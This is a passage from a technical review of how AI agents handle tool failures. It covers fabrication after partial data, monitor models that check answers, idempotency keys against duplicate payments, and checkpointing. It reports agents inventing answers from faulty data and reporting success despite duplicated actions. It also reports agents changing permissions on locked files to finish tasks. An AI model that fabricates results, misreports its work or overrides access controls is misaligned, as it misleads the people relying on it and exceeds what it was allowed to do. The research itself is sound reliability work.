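RetryRealistic calls its alternative explanation silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives it, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on that data.

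The retry counts are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a partial reply never visibly fails, so a run with one tends to be counted in the low-retry group whatever the agent does. The testers therefore also counted how often agents repeated the faulted call. After partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps.

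Better evidence comes from a controlled comparison that kept the task, the tool and the moment of the fault the same and changed only the tool's reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply was misleading partial data, 19.8% when it was valid but empty, and 16.0% when it was a refusal. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and 0% with refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, the rates were 37% and 33%, so silent ingestion explains little of its fabrication.

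### Adding a monitor

The testers then gave each agent a monitor, a second model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that was stronger than any of the agents. After the first error in a run, the monitor reviews every later step and can send corrections, such as telling the agent to stop repeating a refused call. When the agent submits its final answer, ordinary code checks whether the answer's main values appear in any tool reply and recomputes sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. The monitor model checks only whether the answer addresses the question. If a check fails, the agent may revise its answer once.

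An early version left out the code and used only the monitor model's judgment of whether an answer was fabricated. It rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

With the full monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The testers did not try Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, so some of this gain may come from a stronger model's advice rather than from monitoring itself. For Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but correct recovery also fell by 5.7 points.

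The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A shortened reply contains no error, so it does not trigger the step-by-step review, and the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. The code also fails to detect missing data. In the revenue example, it finds no discrepancy because $32,000 is exactly the sum of the rows that the agent received.

### Switching tools and knowing when to stop

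*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that systematically varies the ways an agent can work around a fault, which RetryRealistic does not do, though it covers how agents fail. ToolMaze has 400 tasks that chain together simulated tools, such as a currency converter and a flight-booking service. Some tasks require every tool, while others offer substitutes for one or more steps. Each fault is either explicit (visible) or implicit (invisible), and either transient (affecting one call) or permanent.

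Nine models attempted every task under all four combinations. With a prompt that warned of tool failures, their average recovery rates were as follows:

| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Implicit | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Recovery here means retrying successfully, finding another route, or stopping when no route exists. The low rates for implicit faults are striking because Zhu and colleagues designed the false replies to be obvious to an attentive reader. For example, a reply might contain a negative price, the weather for the wrong city, or a count of ten items above a list of two. Shortened data like RetryRealistic's has no such obvious sign of error.

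When a tool fails permanently, agents are also better at switching to another tool than at stopping. Without the warning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 68% of tasks in which the broken tool had a single-step substitute. It passed 5% of tasks in which there was no substitute and the right response was to stop and report. None of the nine models exceeded 9% on those tasks. The standard prompt may be part of the cause, since it instructs agents to complete every part of the task and never mentions stopping.

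An agent may also remove an obstacle instead of going around it. When RetryRealistic allowed agents to change the permissions on locked files, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct recovery from refusals rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The benchmark counts changing the permissions as success, but in a company's finance system, somebody may have locked the file on purpose. An agent should override a refusal only if its operator has authorized it to do so.

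### Instructions that help and instructions that backfire

The warning in ToolMaze raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with transient implicit faults from 6.75% to 43.25%, but MiniMax-M2.7's stayed at about 9%. Evidently, some models can detect bad data but do not check for it unless prompted.

Vaguer instructions helped less. The RetryRealistic testers told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but after partial data it went from 38% to 40%. Kraishan asked two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. Their detection rate for invisible faults barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

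The ToolMaze prompt lists problems to look for, such as missing fields and unreasonable values, and instructs the agent to stop and report if no tool can complete a step. Sethi and colleagues gave the model an explicit alternative to answering by requiring it to first write a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED. This reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. With instructions to verify the reply but no named way to declare failure, the rate was 4.5% to 6.5%.

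The prompts that produced these gains may also make agents reject good data, but nobody has measured this effect. Every tool in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark fails, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. Zhu and colleagues used their warning only in runs with faults. A developer who copies either prompt should test how often the agent rejects good data because of it.

Advice given after a fault can make matters worse. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) tested this on a private installation of GitLab, a web application where programmers store code and track problems as "issues". Each agent had to read some files, open exactly one issue, write a report and verify the result. Gupta checked both the final state of the application and the steps the agent had taken. Of 1,879 graded runs, 318 left the files and issues in the correct state but failed the full requirements,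 mostly because the agent had skipped required reading.

When agents tried to finish too early, Gupta sent some a list of pending steps with advice on how to proceed, and others a neutral reminder that they could take another turn. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 points compared with the reminder. In all 20 cases where the reminder worked and the advice did not, the agents had hit a rate limit lasting one or five seconds. The advised agents then made no further tool calls and reported the task as incomplete. Their message included the sentence "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", which is a plausible cause, though Gupta could not isolate it. The results for two other older OpenAI models were inconclusive.

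The harness can handle such short faults itself. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o mini fully succeeded in 21 of 48 runs with rate limits. One automatic retry raised that to 46, the same number as with the neutral reminder.

Gupta also reports some of the few results on recent models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, with or without advice. The harness already had an automatic recovery policy, and the prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and the report, so the agents had little to work out. Bad advice can still hurt a better model. In a separate experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, advice lowered the score by about eight points, and the entire drop occurred during bursts of server errors.

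### Where the error appears in the conversation

The same guidance can have different effects depending on where it appears in the conversation. A harness normally leaves an error in the message that holds the tool's reply. Woo and colleagues placed identically worded guidance at different points in the conversation and recorded what each of 13 open models did next.

When the tool message contained a temporary error and there was no guidance, five of the first six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases, although retrying was the right response. When the researchers deleted the failed call and described the error in the user's message instead, the same five models almost always acted correctly.

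However, deleting the failed call could keep a model from stopping when it should. In cases where stopping was the right response, Llama-3.3-70B stopped 95% of the time with the original conversation but only 2% of the time after the deletion. It stopped 100% of the time when the failed call was kept and the note was added as a new user message. A smaller Llama model had the same problem, and even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" did not make it stop.

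Woo and colleagues built the safer arrangement into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, this raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks. The software inferred the kind of each error from its text and gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A competing method that was given the exact kind did 17 to 19 points better. Tools could supply this information by labeling each error as temporary or permanent.

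In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the new arrangement, the agent still wrote a results file, necessarily with invented contents, in 5 of 12 runs. With the arrangement, it reported the refusal in all 12. Visible errors can evidently lead to fabrication too, at least in models of this size. Woo and colleagues warn against using their retry guidance for payments and other side effects unless something else prevents duplicates.

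### When a surprising reply is correct

An agent that distrusts every unexpected reply would also be useless. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks, in fields like medicine and finance, where the tools work as intended but return values that differ from what a model probably remembers. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result faithfully in 86.3% of the tasks.

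In most failures, the model answered without calling the tool, which happened in 12% to 29% of tasks. Most models ignored a tool's result in less than 6% of tasks, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in 30%.

ToolFailBench and ToolMaze reward opposite reactions when a tool's reply conflicts with what the model expects. Some replies are clearly wrong, such as a negative price. When a reply is unexpected but possible, the model has reason to check a second source.

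### Wrong messages from another agent

In systems that divide a task among several agents, one agent might read an invoice and tell another how much to charge. If the first agent writes "$210", the second receives the amount stated as fact, with no error flag, and may never see the database reply it came from.

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) defined 15 faults for such systems and injected them by altering prompts, rewriting agents' outputs or rerouting messages. To imitate a false claim, a second model replaces facts in a message with plausible but wrong ones, or presents likely claims as certain. Another fault adds an instruction to treat everything a particular agent writes as true. Routing faults send a message repeatedly, or back to its sender, without changing its text.

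Agent teams that sent work back for correction neutralized more than 40% of the faults that caused a one-way sequence of agents to collapse. Stronger models reasoned better about meaning but were more vulnerable to corrupted prompts, because they followed the bad instructions more strictly.

An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), also found that a team's structure affects how well it handles errors. When some agents made deliberate mistakes, performance fell by 5.5% in teams where one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. Letting agents challenge each other's outputs and adding an inspector to correct messages recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

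In the invoice task, a reviewing agent would need access to the original order. If it sees only the first agent's message, it can check the wording and arithmetic, but it has no more reason to question the $210 than the agent that makes the charge.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Reasoning before acting may help an agent notice errors, and RetryRealistic offers some support for this. When the testers stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and after partial data it rose from 38% to 52%. Correct recovery did not change. DeepSeek-V4, the only one of the four models that the paper describes as a reasoning model, also fabricated least, but this is not strong evidence because it differs from the others in many other ways.

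For a closer comparison, Kraishan paired three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovery rates did not differ reliably between the two groups. The detection gap was clearest for Qwen. The gap may be partly an artifact of the method, because the judge could count only what an agent wrote after the tool's reply, and a reasoning model might notice a problem while thinking but not mention it.

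These findings are compatible because the RetryRealistic testers removed written reasoning entirely, while Kraishan compared ordinary models, which could still comment on their actions, with models that had an extra thinking phase. Some reasoning may keep models from carelessly accepting bad data, even if more reasoning adds little.

Reflection after a failure also starts only once the agent knows that something failed, so an invisible fault may not trigger it. The agent that reported $32,000 could have rechecked its addition many times and got the same answer, but counting the rows in the original table would have given it a reason to doubt the total. In *ReliabilityBench*, the reflecting design recovered from fewer errors than the simpler one, though chance could explain the gap.

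## Calls with unknown outcomes and repeated actions

Suppose the invoice agent asks the payment service to charge a customer $120 and gets a timeout. The timeout shows that something went wrong, but not whether the customer has paid. The request may never have reached the service. The service may have made the charge but failed to get its reply back to the agent. Or the request may still be in a queue and go through a minute later.

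This problem long predates agents. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) point out in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, that a client whose request timed out cannot tell whether a retry is safe. In the invoice task, the charge must happen exactly once, and the agent has to choose its next step without knowing which of the three cases it is in.

Consider three policies. An agent that retries at once simply sends the request again. An agent that checks first looks up the customer's charges and sends the request again only if the charge is missing. An agent that uses an idempotency key puts a label such as "invoice-1047-charge" on the first request and repeats the request with the same label. The table shows how many times the customer pays under each policy, and what happens if the agent does nothing:

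| Policy | Charge never made | Charge made, reply lost | Charge still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Check, then retry | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Checking fails only in the last column. The lookup correctly shows no charge, the agent sends a second request, and then the original goes through as well. The agent did what a careful clerk would do, and the customer still paid $240. (The middle column also assumes an up-to-date lookup. If the list of charges lags by two minutes, checking can fail there too.)

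### Why checking cannot guarantee a single charge

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no cleverer way of checking solves this. The proof compares a world in which the service never executes the original request with a world in which it executes the request late. It rests on these assumptions:

- The service accepts no idempotency key and makes a new charge for every request it executes.
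- The agent acts only on what it observes, and nothing it can consult reveals a request that is still in progress. It also cannot cancel one.
- If the original request never executes, the agent always completes the task within some time *T* after the timeout.
- A lookup may lag behind the ledger by a time λ, which can be zero.
- Nobody knows an upper limit on how late the original may execute, so its delay δ can be longer than *T* + λ.

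The proof then takes four steps:

1. In the world where the original never executes, the agent can complete the task only by sending the request again. It therefore does so at some moment before *T* has passed.
2. In the world where the original executes late, the ledger is still empty at that moment, so every lookup has returned the same result as in the other world.
3. The agent has observed the same things in both worlds, so it sends the request again in both. If it chooses partly at random, the same random choices lead to the same action.
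4. In the late world, the second request produces one charge and the original later produces another.

For example, an agent that retries a charge if it hasn't gone through within ten minutes will charge twice if the original goes through after eleven. Raising the limit to an hour doesn't prevent this, because the original could still go through after 61 minutes.

Changing these assumptions gives the agent other options. If the service guarantees that no request executes more than Δ after the timeout, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. If the agent doesn't have to complete the task, it can report the payment as uncertain or ask a person who can see pending requests. In some runs, it would then honestly report a failure where a retry would have worked.

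### Why a reused key can

Li's other proposition is that the request takes effect exactly once if the agent repeats it with the same key until the service acknowledges it. This assumes that the service executes each key at most once, answers any repeat with the original outcome, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The service charges the customer at most once because all copies of the request, including any still in a queue, carry the same key, and at least once because the agent retries until it receives an acknowledgement.

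The argument also depends on some easily overlooked conditions. The first request must carry the key, because a key added on the retry cannot be matched to an original that had none. Retries must have the same contents as the original. The service must store the key for as long as a copy might arrive, and the sender must eventually receive an acknowledgement.

Real services meet these conditions only in part. *Idempotent requests*, a page in the payment company Stripe's documentation, describes a contract close to the one in the proof. Stripe rejects a repeated key if the parameters have changed. However, the older version of its API saves the reply to the first request, even if it is a server error, and returns it to every retry. The key still prevents a double charge, but the agent may never receive a success message by retrying. In the newer version, Stripe tries to complete failed work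 when the client retries.

Keys also expire. Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and then treats a request with that key as new. The billing company Chargebee recognizes a repeat for only 30 minutes, so an agent that waits 40 minutes for a person's advice and then retries with the original key could charge the customer again.

A retry may also arrive while the original request is still running. The draft standard recommends that the service return a "conflict" error, and Jena and colleagues note that the client need not correct anything before trying again. An agent that takes this error as a rejection and retries with a new key would lose its protection against repeating the action while the original request could still succeed.

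### The Limbo experiment

To find out what agents do in practice, Li built Limbo, a sandbox of six simulated services: billing, tickets, email, social media posts, a database and software deployment. Its twelve task templates resemble everyday office work, such as billing two or three customers for an invoice and notifying finance.

Limbo has twelve fault modes. Seven return a timeout or server error that leaves the outcome unknown. The write may have run, run for only half of a batch, or not run at all, or it may still run later. A late write runs either 90 simulated seconds after the request or after a random delay of between 40 seconds and two hours. In an eighth mode, double delivery, the network delivers the same request to the service twice and the agent sees an ordinary success message. The other four return plain errors, such as a rate limit, and the request has no effect.

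The agent can look things up, wait, or ask a simulated operator, who knows the truth and answers after 15 simulated minutes. Each task ends with an instruction to do everything exactly once. Grading uses only the ledger of completed side effects, and a duplicate counts even if the agent later refunds it.

Li graded 25,930 runs. Nine models ran in a minimal harness, and some of them also ran in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). In the basic setting, only two of the eleven kinds of write that create something new accept a key. Billing is one of them, but tickets and email are not. In the invoice task, a key would prevent a duplicate charge, but the agent could still open two tickets or email finance twice.

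When the reply to a write was lost, the six strongest models, which Li calls frontier models, nearly always checked whether the write had gone through before retrying, and they duplicated only 0.5% of writes. When the write went through but the service returned a server error, they duplicated 8%. Two weaker models duplicated 18% and 47% in the same two situations.

The advantage of the stronger models largely disappeared when looking could not help. The frontier models duplicated 56% of writes that completed late and 74% of those the network delivered twice. The first column below combines lost replies, misleading server errors and half-finished batches:

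| Model | A lookup can settle it | Late completion | Double delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

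GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its planned runs, and Li leaves it out of the averages. Comparisons between models are only rough, because there are just twelve templates and runs of the same template resemble each other. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 25% has a 95% interval of 13% to 42%, which overlaps with GPT-6 Sol's.

The figures for double delivery are nearly identical because the agent gets no error to react to. The result depends only on whether the agent sent an idempotency key in advance and whether the service accepted it. The 74% mostly reflects the mix of writes in the benchmark, and a benchmark with more services that accept keys would give a lower number.

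### How careful agents still duplicate

In two published runs, an agent had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. The request to post timed out, but the post was due to appear later. Claude Opus 5.5 listed the LinkedIn posts, found nothing, posted again, listed the posts once more and reported the task as completed. The original post then appeared 90 seconds after the first request, so the announcement was published twice. GPT-6 Astra also listed the posts, but it asked the operator what to do instead of posting again, and the announcement appeared once.

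In 123 runs with late completion, the agent waited at least a minute before sending the write again, and all 123 produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents were using a lookup with a documented lag, and they waited for that lag to pass, counting from the error. But the lag begins when the original request completes, and the agents had no way of knowing when that would be. Of the 84 runs in which the agent never repeated the write, 99% had exactly one effect.

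Having a lookup could make duplicate writes more likely. In runs where the original write took effect, frontier models duplicated it 13% of the time with no lookup, 28% with an up-to-date lookup and 31% with a lookup that lagged. They asked the operator in 87% of cases when they had no lookup, but trusted the lookup when they had one.

When the timed-out write had never run, the agents completed 99% of tasks and duplicated the write in 0.6% of runs, so they were not reckless in general. They also were not using a flaw in the simulation to guess whether the write had taken effect. In pairs of runs that differed only in that respect, their first actions agreed 87% of the time, about as often as in two runs of the same situation.

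Removing the task's closing instruction to act exactly once raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup can settle, mostly among the weaker models, and from 58% to 71% on late completion. Few real instructions contain such a sentence, so ordinary users may see higher rates than the headline ones. Deleting the notes about lag from the tool descriptions also raised duplicates, from 22% to 34%.

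### Model, harness or tool contract

Li also asked how much of the variation in duplicates each part of the system accounts for. The tool contract here means what a service promises, such as whether it accepts keys and how current its lookups are. The method fits a statistical model and divides the variation it can explain among the factors, averaging over the orders in which one could add them:

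| Factor | A lookup can settle the fault | A lookup cannot settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Kind of fault | 18% | 10% |

In a separate experiment with four harnesses, the choice of harness accounted for 3% of the explained variation on the faults that a lookup can settle and none on the other faults.

Such shares depend on what the experimenter chose to vary. That harness experiment used only frontier models, which differed less, so the model's share on the settleable faults fell to 39%, just below the contract's 42%. Li added the split between the two groups of faults after registering the analysis plan. The planned analysis pooled the groups and found shares of 9% for the model and 36% for the contract. The split analysis is still more informative because the proof predicts that the groups should behave differently.

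Li also tested the contract's effect directly by making every write that could create a duplicate accept a key, and changing nothing else. Duplicates across four models fell from 28% to 4%. They fell from 61% to 9% for late completion and from 74% to 7% for double delivery. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs without being instructed to.

The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. In 432 cases, agents repeated a late write with its original key, and none caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first request had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two cases, an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both ended in a duplicate.

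### Waiting compared with keys

Waiting out a known time limit removes the need for keys, so Li measured the drawbacks of waiting. A layer around the tools held back each repeated write until a chosen time had passed since the original request, allowed for the documented lag, and then checked whether the original write had taken effect.

When every late write landed after exactly 90 seconds, every action was done exactly once in 99% of runs with a two-minute wait, compared with 91% with keys as the agents used them. A one-minute wait was too short and reached only 43%. Runs with the two-minute wait took 3.8 simulated minutes on average, compared with 2.9 without it.

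With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, no choice of waiting time worked as well as keys:

| Method | Every action exactly once | Average simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
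| Keys, attached automatically | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

An hour's wait was long enough in only 82% of the cases, and in the rest any repeat caused a duplicate. The exact percentages depend on the distribution Li chose for the delays, and the longest delays in real services may be much shorter. If a payment company promised that every request finishes or fails within two minutes, waiting that long would prevent duplicates caused by late completion. It would not prevent those caused by double delivery, because the agent would have no reason to wait.

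### Retries and guards in the harness

GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI had duplicate rates of 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for the minimal harness with largely the same models. Harnesses may still matter, because Li removed some of their differences by giving them all the same introductory instructions and blocking their other tools where possible.

When the software around the model silently retried requests up to three times after timeouts and server errors, as many programming libraries do by default, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Every lost reply led to a duplicate action before any error reached the model. Retrying only after "too many requests" and "service unavailable" replies did no harm, because in Limbo those replies mean that the action was not carried out. In Gupta's GitLab tests, automatic retries after rate-limit errors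 rescued most failed runs for the same reason. Developers who want automatic retries therefore need to distinguish errors that mean the action did not happen from errors that leave this uncertain.

A layer can also check whether a write took effect before repeating it. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) built such a layer in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. Its check returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and it repeats a write only on "false". They found that it produced far fewer duplicates than an agent told to retry without checking, but they acknowledge that without keys a small window for duplicates remains. Limbo's late writes fall in that window. When Li reproduced the method, it raised the exactly-once rate of the weakest model tested from 59% to 62%, but made almost no difference to the frontier models, which were already checking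 for themselves.

Li then added a fuller version, called the guard, which attaches keys where the service accepts them, checks again after the documented lag, blocks repeats that can't be verified and tells the model when an outcome is unknown. The guard raised the weakest model to 76%, but it increased GPT-6 Sol's duplicates on late completion from 50% to 71%. GPT-6 Sol was told that the guard would verify before any repeat. It then asked the operator less often (in 3% of runs instead of 12%) and relied on a check that could not detect the pending request. Li recommends attaching keys without telling the model and making no promises about verification.

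### Duplicates that nobody reports

At the end of each run, the agent had to state whether the task was complete and list any actions it was unsure about. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. The agent reported success in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

These failures are silent, but the agent's report isn't necessarily dishonest. After a double delivery, the agent has seen one request and one success message, so an honest report would say that everything went well. After a late completion, the agent has seen a timeout in the conversation and has good reason to mention it. In either case, someone in finance who reads only the report has no reason to look for a second email or ticket. A check of the services' own records has to run late enough to include writes that were still in progress when the agent finished.

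### Permission to retry and the result of retrying

Suppose the invoice agent retries immediately without a key, and the original charge never went through. The customer pays once, the ledger is correct, and the agent's report is true. This run passes the grading rule suggested earlier, which compares the report with the state of the services. But the agent took a risk, because the same retry would have cost the customer $120 in the other two cases.

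*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore grades the decision to retry separately from its result. It permits a retry if a valid key protects it, with the same operation and contents and within the period for which the service remembers keys. It also permits one if the evidence rules out every case in which the original call has taken effect or still could. A status lookup that distinguishes "failed for good" from "pending" meets that standard, but finding no charge in a list that may be out of date does not.

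The test shows the model a timeout and an inconclusive lookup, then lets it make one decision. The grader works out the result of that decision in three cases: the original call never ran, is still running, or ran but is not yet visible. Retrying with the original key produces one effect in every case, while retrying with a different key produces one effect if the original call never ran and two otherwise. If the model leaves the outcome unresolved instead of retrying, it causes no duplicate, but the job remains undone if the original call never ran.

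Liu and colleagues used this to test how easily a misleading label can spoil a safe recovery. The prompt explained the rules, gave the original key and, in some versions, displayed an extra key that was useless for the purpose. GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions for each version:

| Description of the extra key | Retried with the right key | Retried with the wrong key | Left it open |
|---|---|---|---|
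| No extra key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Neither of the last two versions produced any duplicates, so a count of duplicates would rate them equally, even though the model finished the job almost twice as often in one of them. Counting correct results overstates how well the model did. For the "candidate" version, 41 of the 120 simulated outcomes were correct and complete, but 11 of these came from retries with the wrong key that happened to hit the harmless case.

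GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the right key every time, so the weakness may be specific to Luna. Liu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and limited their answers to 256 tokens, which probably made the task harder. They also tested only four tasks, all from software development, such as creating an issue or a release.

In another experiment, the prompt offered no key and either described the evidence only as "weak" or did not describe it. Terra and the older GPT-5.4 still mostly retried. They retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options, mainly on two of the four tasks. The order of the options should not affect a decision about a customer's money, though Liu and colleagues do not call either choice wrong, because the prompt never explained that a write might still be pending.

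A single decision is also a poor guide to a whole run. In a similar single-decision test without a key, GPT-5.6 Sol left the call's outcome unresolved all 128 times. In Limbo, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, the same model duplicated 65% of late writes. The tasks and settings differ, but an agent that declines to retry at one step may well retry a few steps later.

### Harm that a count of duplicates misses

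Limbo and RetryBench both inject their faults, whereas *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies failures that agents caused themselves in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. These agents write short programs that make several tool calls in a row. In the invoice task, such a program might charge the customer and then crash on the next line because the agent misspelled a field in the ticket request. No reply was lost and the ledger shows the charge, but if the agent corrects the spelling and reruns the whole program, the customer pays twice.

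Trofimov and Novikov drew a random sample of 200 suspected cases from recorded runs and replayed them, saving the databases before the crash, after it and at the end. In 145 cases, the saved databases showed that some writes had taken effect before the crash. They could judge what happened next in 143 of these, and in 30 the agent did something the task did not allow and never repaired it. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that 24.6% of recoveries from such crashes are harmful, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%.

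Twenty of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. In four others, the agent deleted something unrelated to the task, for example by emptying a shopping cart that the user had filled earlier. In the remaining six, it made a new but wrong change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for or saving the text of a message as a street address.

A simple monitor for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications, but only 41% of all harm in the full sample. It cannot detect a wrong order that the agent places only once, and an idempotency key would not stop such an order either. Trofimov and Novikov recommend comparing the final state with the task and limiting which changes an agent may make while it recovers.

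The study does not claim that the crash caused the agent to order the wrong product, which might have happened without a crash. The evidence also comes mostly from older models, and only 9 of the 200 cases involved models from 2026. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounted for more than half of the confirmed cases, and 136 of the 145 involved a single shopping app. The 24.6% rate is therefore a poor estimate for current agents in a finance department. The kinds of harm are more likely than the rate to apply to those agents.

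### Who should supply the key

A key works only if it stays the same on every attempt, so some part of the system has to remember it. In Limbo, the model usually kept the key the same. In a pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, gpt-oss-20b had to label each operation and reuse the label when repeating it, but it gave the same operation a new label when it rewrote its program. Harm did not measurably decrease, even when the software blocked all unlabeled writes. The pilot had only 17 cases and one prompt, and Limbo's models were much stronger, but the same failure caused Limbo's two "-retry1" duplicates.

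The harness could instead derive the key from the contents of the call, so that identical requests always get the same key. Trofimov and Novikov found that this would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly the contents are compared. It would also have matched legitimate writes in 30 cases, for example when an agent emptied a cart and correctly added the same product again. In the invoice task, a customer who owes $120 in both March and April might pay only once.

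The wrapper by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also includes the time, rounded to an interval, in the key, so the same action gets different keys in March and April. But if a harness recalculated the key for a retry that fell into the next interval, the key would change and no longer protect against a duplicate action. It is safer for the harness to create one key for each intended action, save it before sending the first request, and reuse it for every retry, whatever key the model proposes. Li recommends fixing the key this way. The saved key also matters when a harness restores an old checkpoint and runs the same step again.

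All of this requires a service that accepts keys. Jena and colleagues list more than a dozen organizations that do, including PayPal, Square and Adyen, but most of them handle payments, and they use different names for the field. The draft has reached its eighth revision without becoming a standard, and Jena and colleagues warn in it that a client cannot assume an unfamiliar server will honour a key. Limbo's experiment with keys on every write shows what agents would do if ticket and mail services offered keys too, but it does not show that many of these services do.

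MCP does not fill the gap either. A server can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this mark as a hint that clients must not trust unless they trust the server, and reports that many servers leave their tools unmarked. Marking a tool also does not make it safe to repeat. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that, under the July 2026 revision, a client whose HTTP connection breaks while it waits for a reply must resend the request with a new request number. If the payment service had already taken the $120, the new number would not identify the second request as a repeat, so the key has to be one of the tool's inputs.

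## Interrupting and resuming a task

When a reply is lost, an agent cannot determine whether its request took effect, but after a crash it may have no record of sending the request at all. If the harness stops just after the payment service takes the $120, the process that resumes the task can use only what the harness had saved, and the last save may predate the charge.

### Four ways to continue

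Pausing leaves a run intact while it waits, for example for a person's approval. Restarting discards the run's progress and begins the task again. Replaying goes through the recorded steps again but takes their results from the record. Resuming loads a checkpoint, which is a saved state, and continues from there. Each needs different things to survive:

| | Conversation and plan | Files | Approvals | Actions already taken outside |
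|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep the record |
| Restart | Discard | Return to the starting version | Ask again | Keep the record, or undo the actions |
| Replay | Rebuild from the record | Rebuild from the record | Reuse the recorded answer | Return the recorded results without acting again |
| Resume | Load from the checkpoint | Load the version from the same moment | Load, noting which ones the agent has used | Load the record and add anything that happened since |

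Restarting a task is safe only if the operator can also reset the outside systems it affects. A finance department, for example, cannot reset a customer's bank account. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test suite for agents, can reset its tests, so it reruns each unfinished one from the beginning in a fresh environment. It does not continue a batch if the code or environment has changed.

A paused run also tends to become one that must be restored from storage. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found idle periods lasting from seconds to whole nights in 35,037 working sessions of coding agents. Keeping a machine reserved all night is wasteful, so the paper recommends moving a waiting run's files and terminal into storage. Continuing the run then depends on what the operator stored.

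An agent needs to save its plan in a form it can use when it resumes. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a short list of requirements, each marked as pending, verified or invalidated, along with useful values and the evidence for each verdict. For the invoice task, the list might hold "customer charged: verified", the charge number and the ledger entry that proves it. An agent could continue from this list without rereading its whole history. The system considerably raised success rates on long computer tasks, but those results do not show its effect on resumption separately.

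### What a checkpoint saves

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore agents. They found three kinds of checkpoint.

Framework-state checkpoints store what the harness manages, such as the conversation, the results so far and the remaining steps. LangGraph, a library for building agents as graphs of steps, saves a checkpoint after each step or group of parallel steps. CrewAI, which coordinates teams of agents, saves one after each task by default.

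Workspace-state checkpoints, which save the files the agent is working on, are common in coding agents. Hermes saves the files just before it changes them, while Cline saves them afterwards and lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both.

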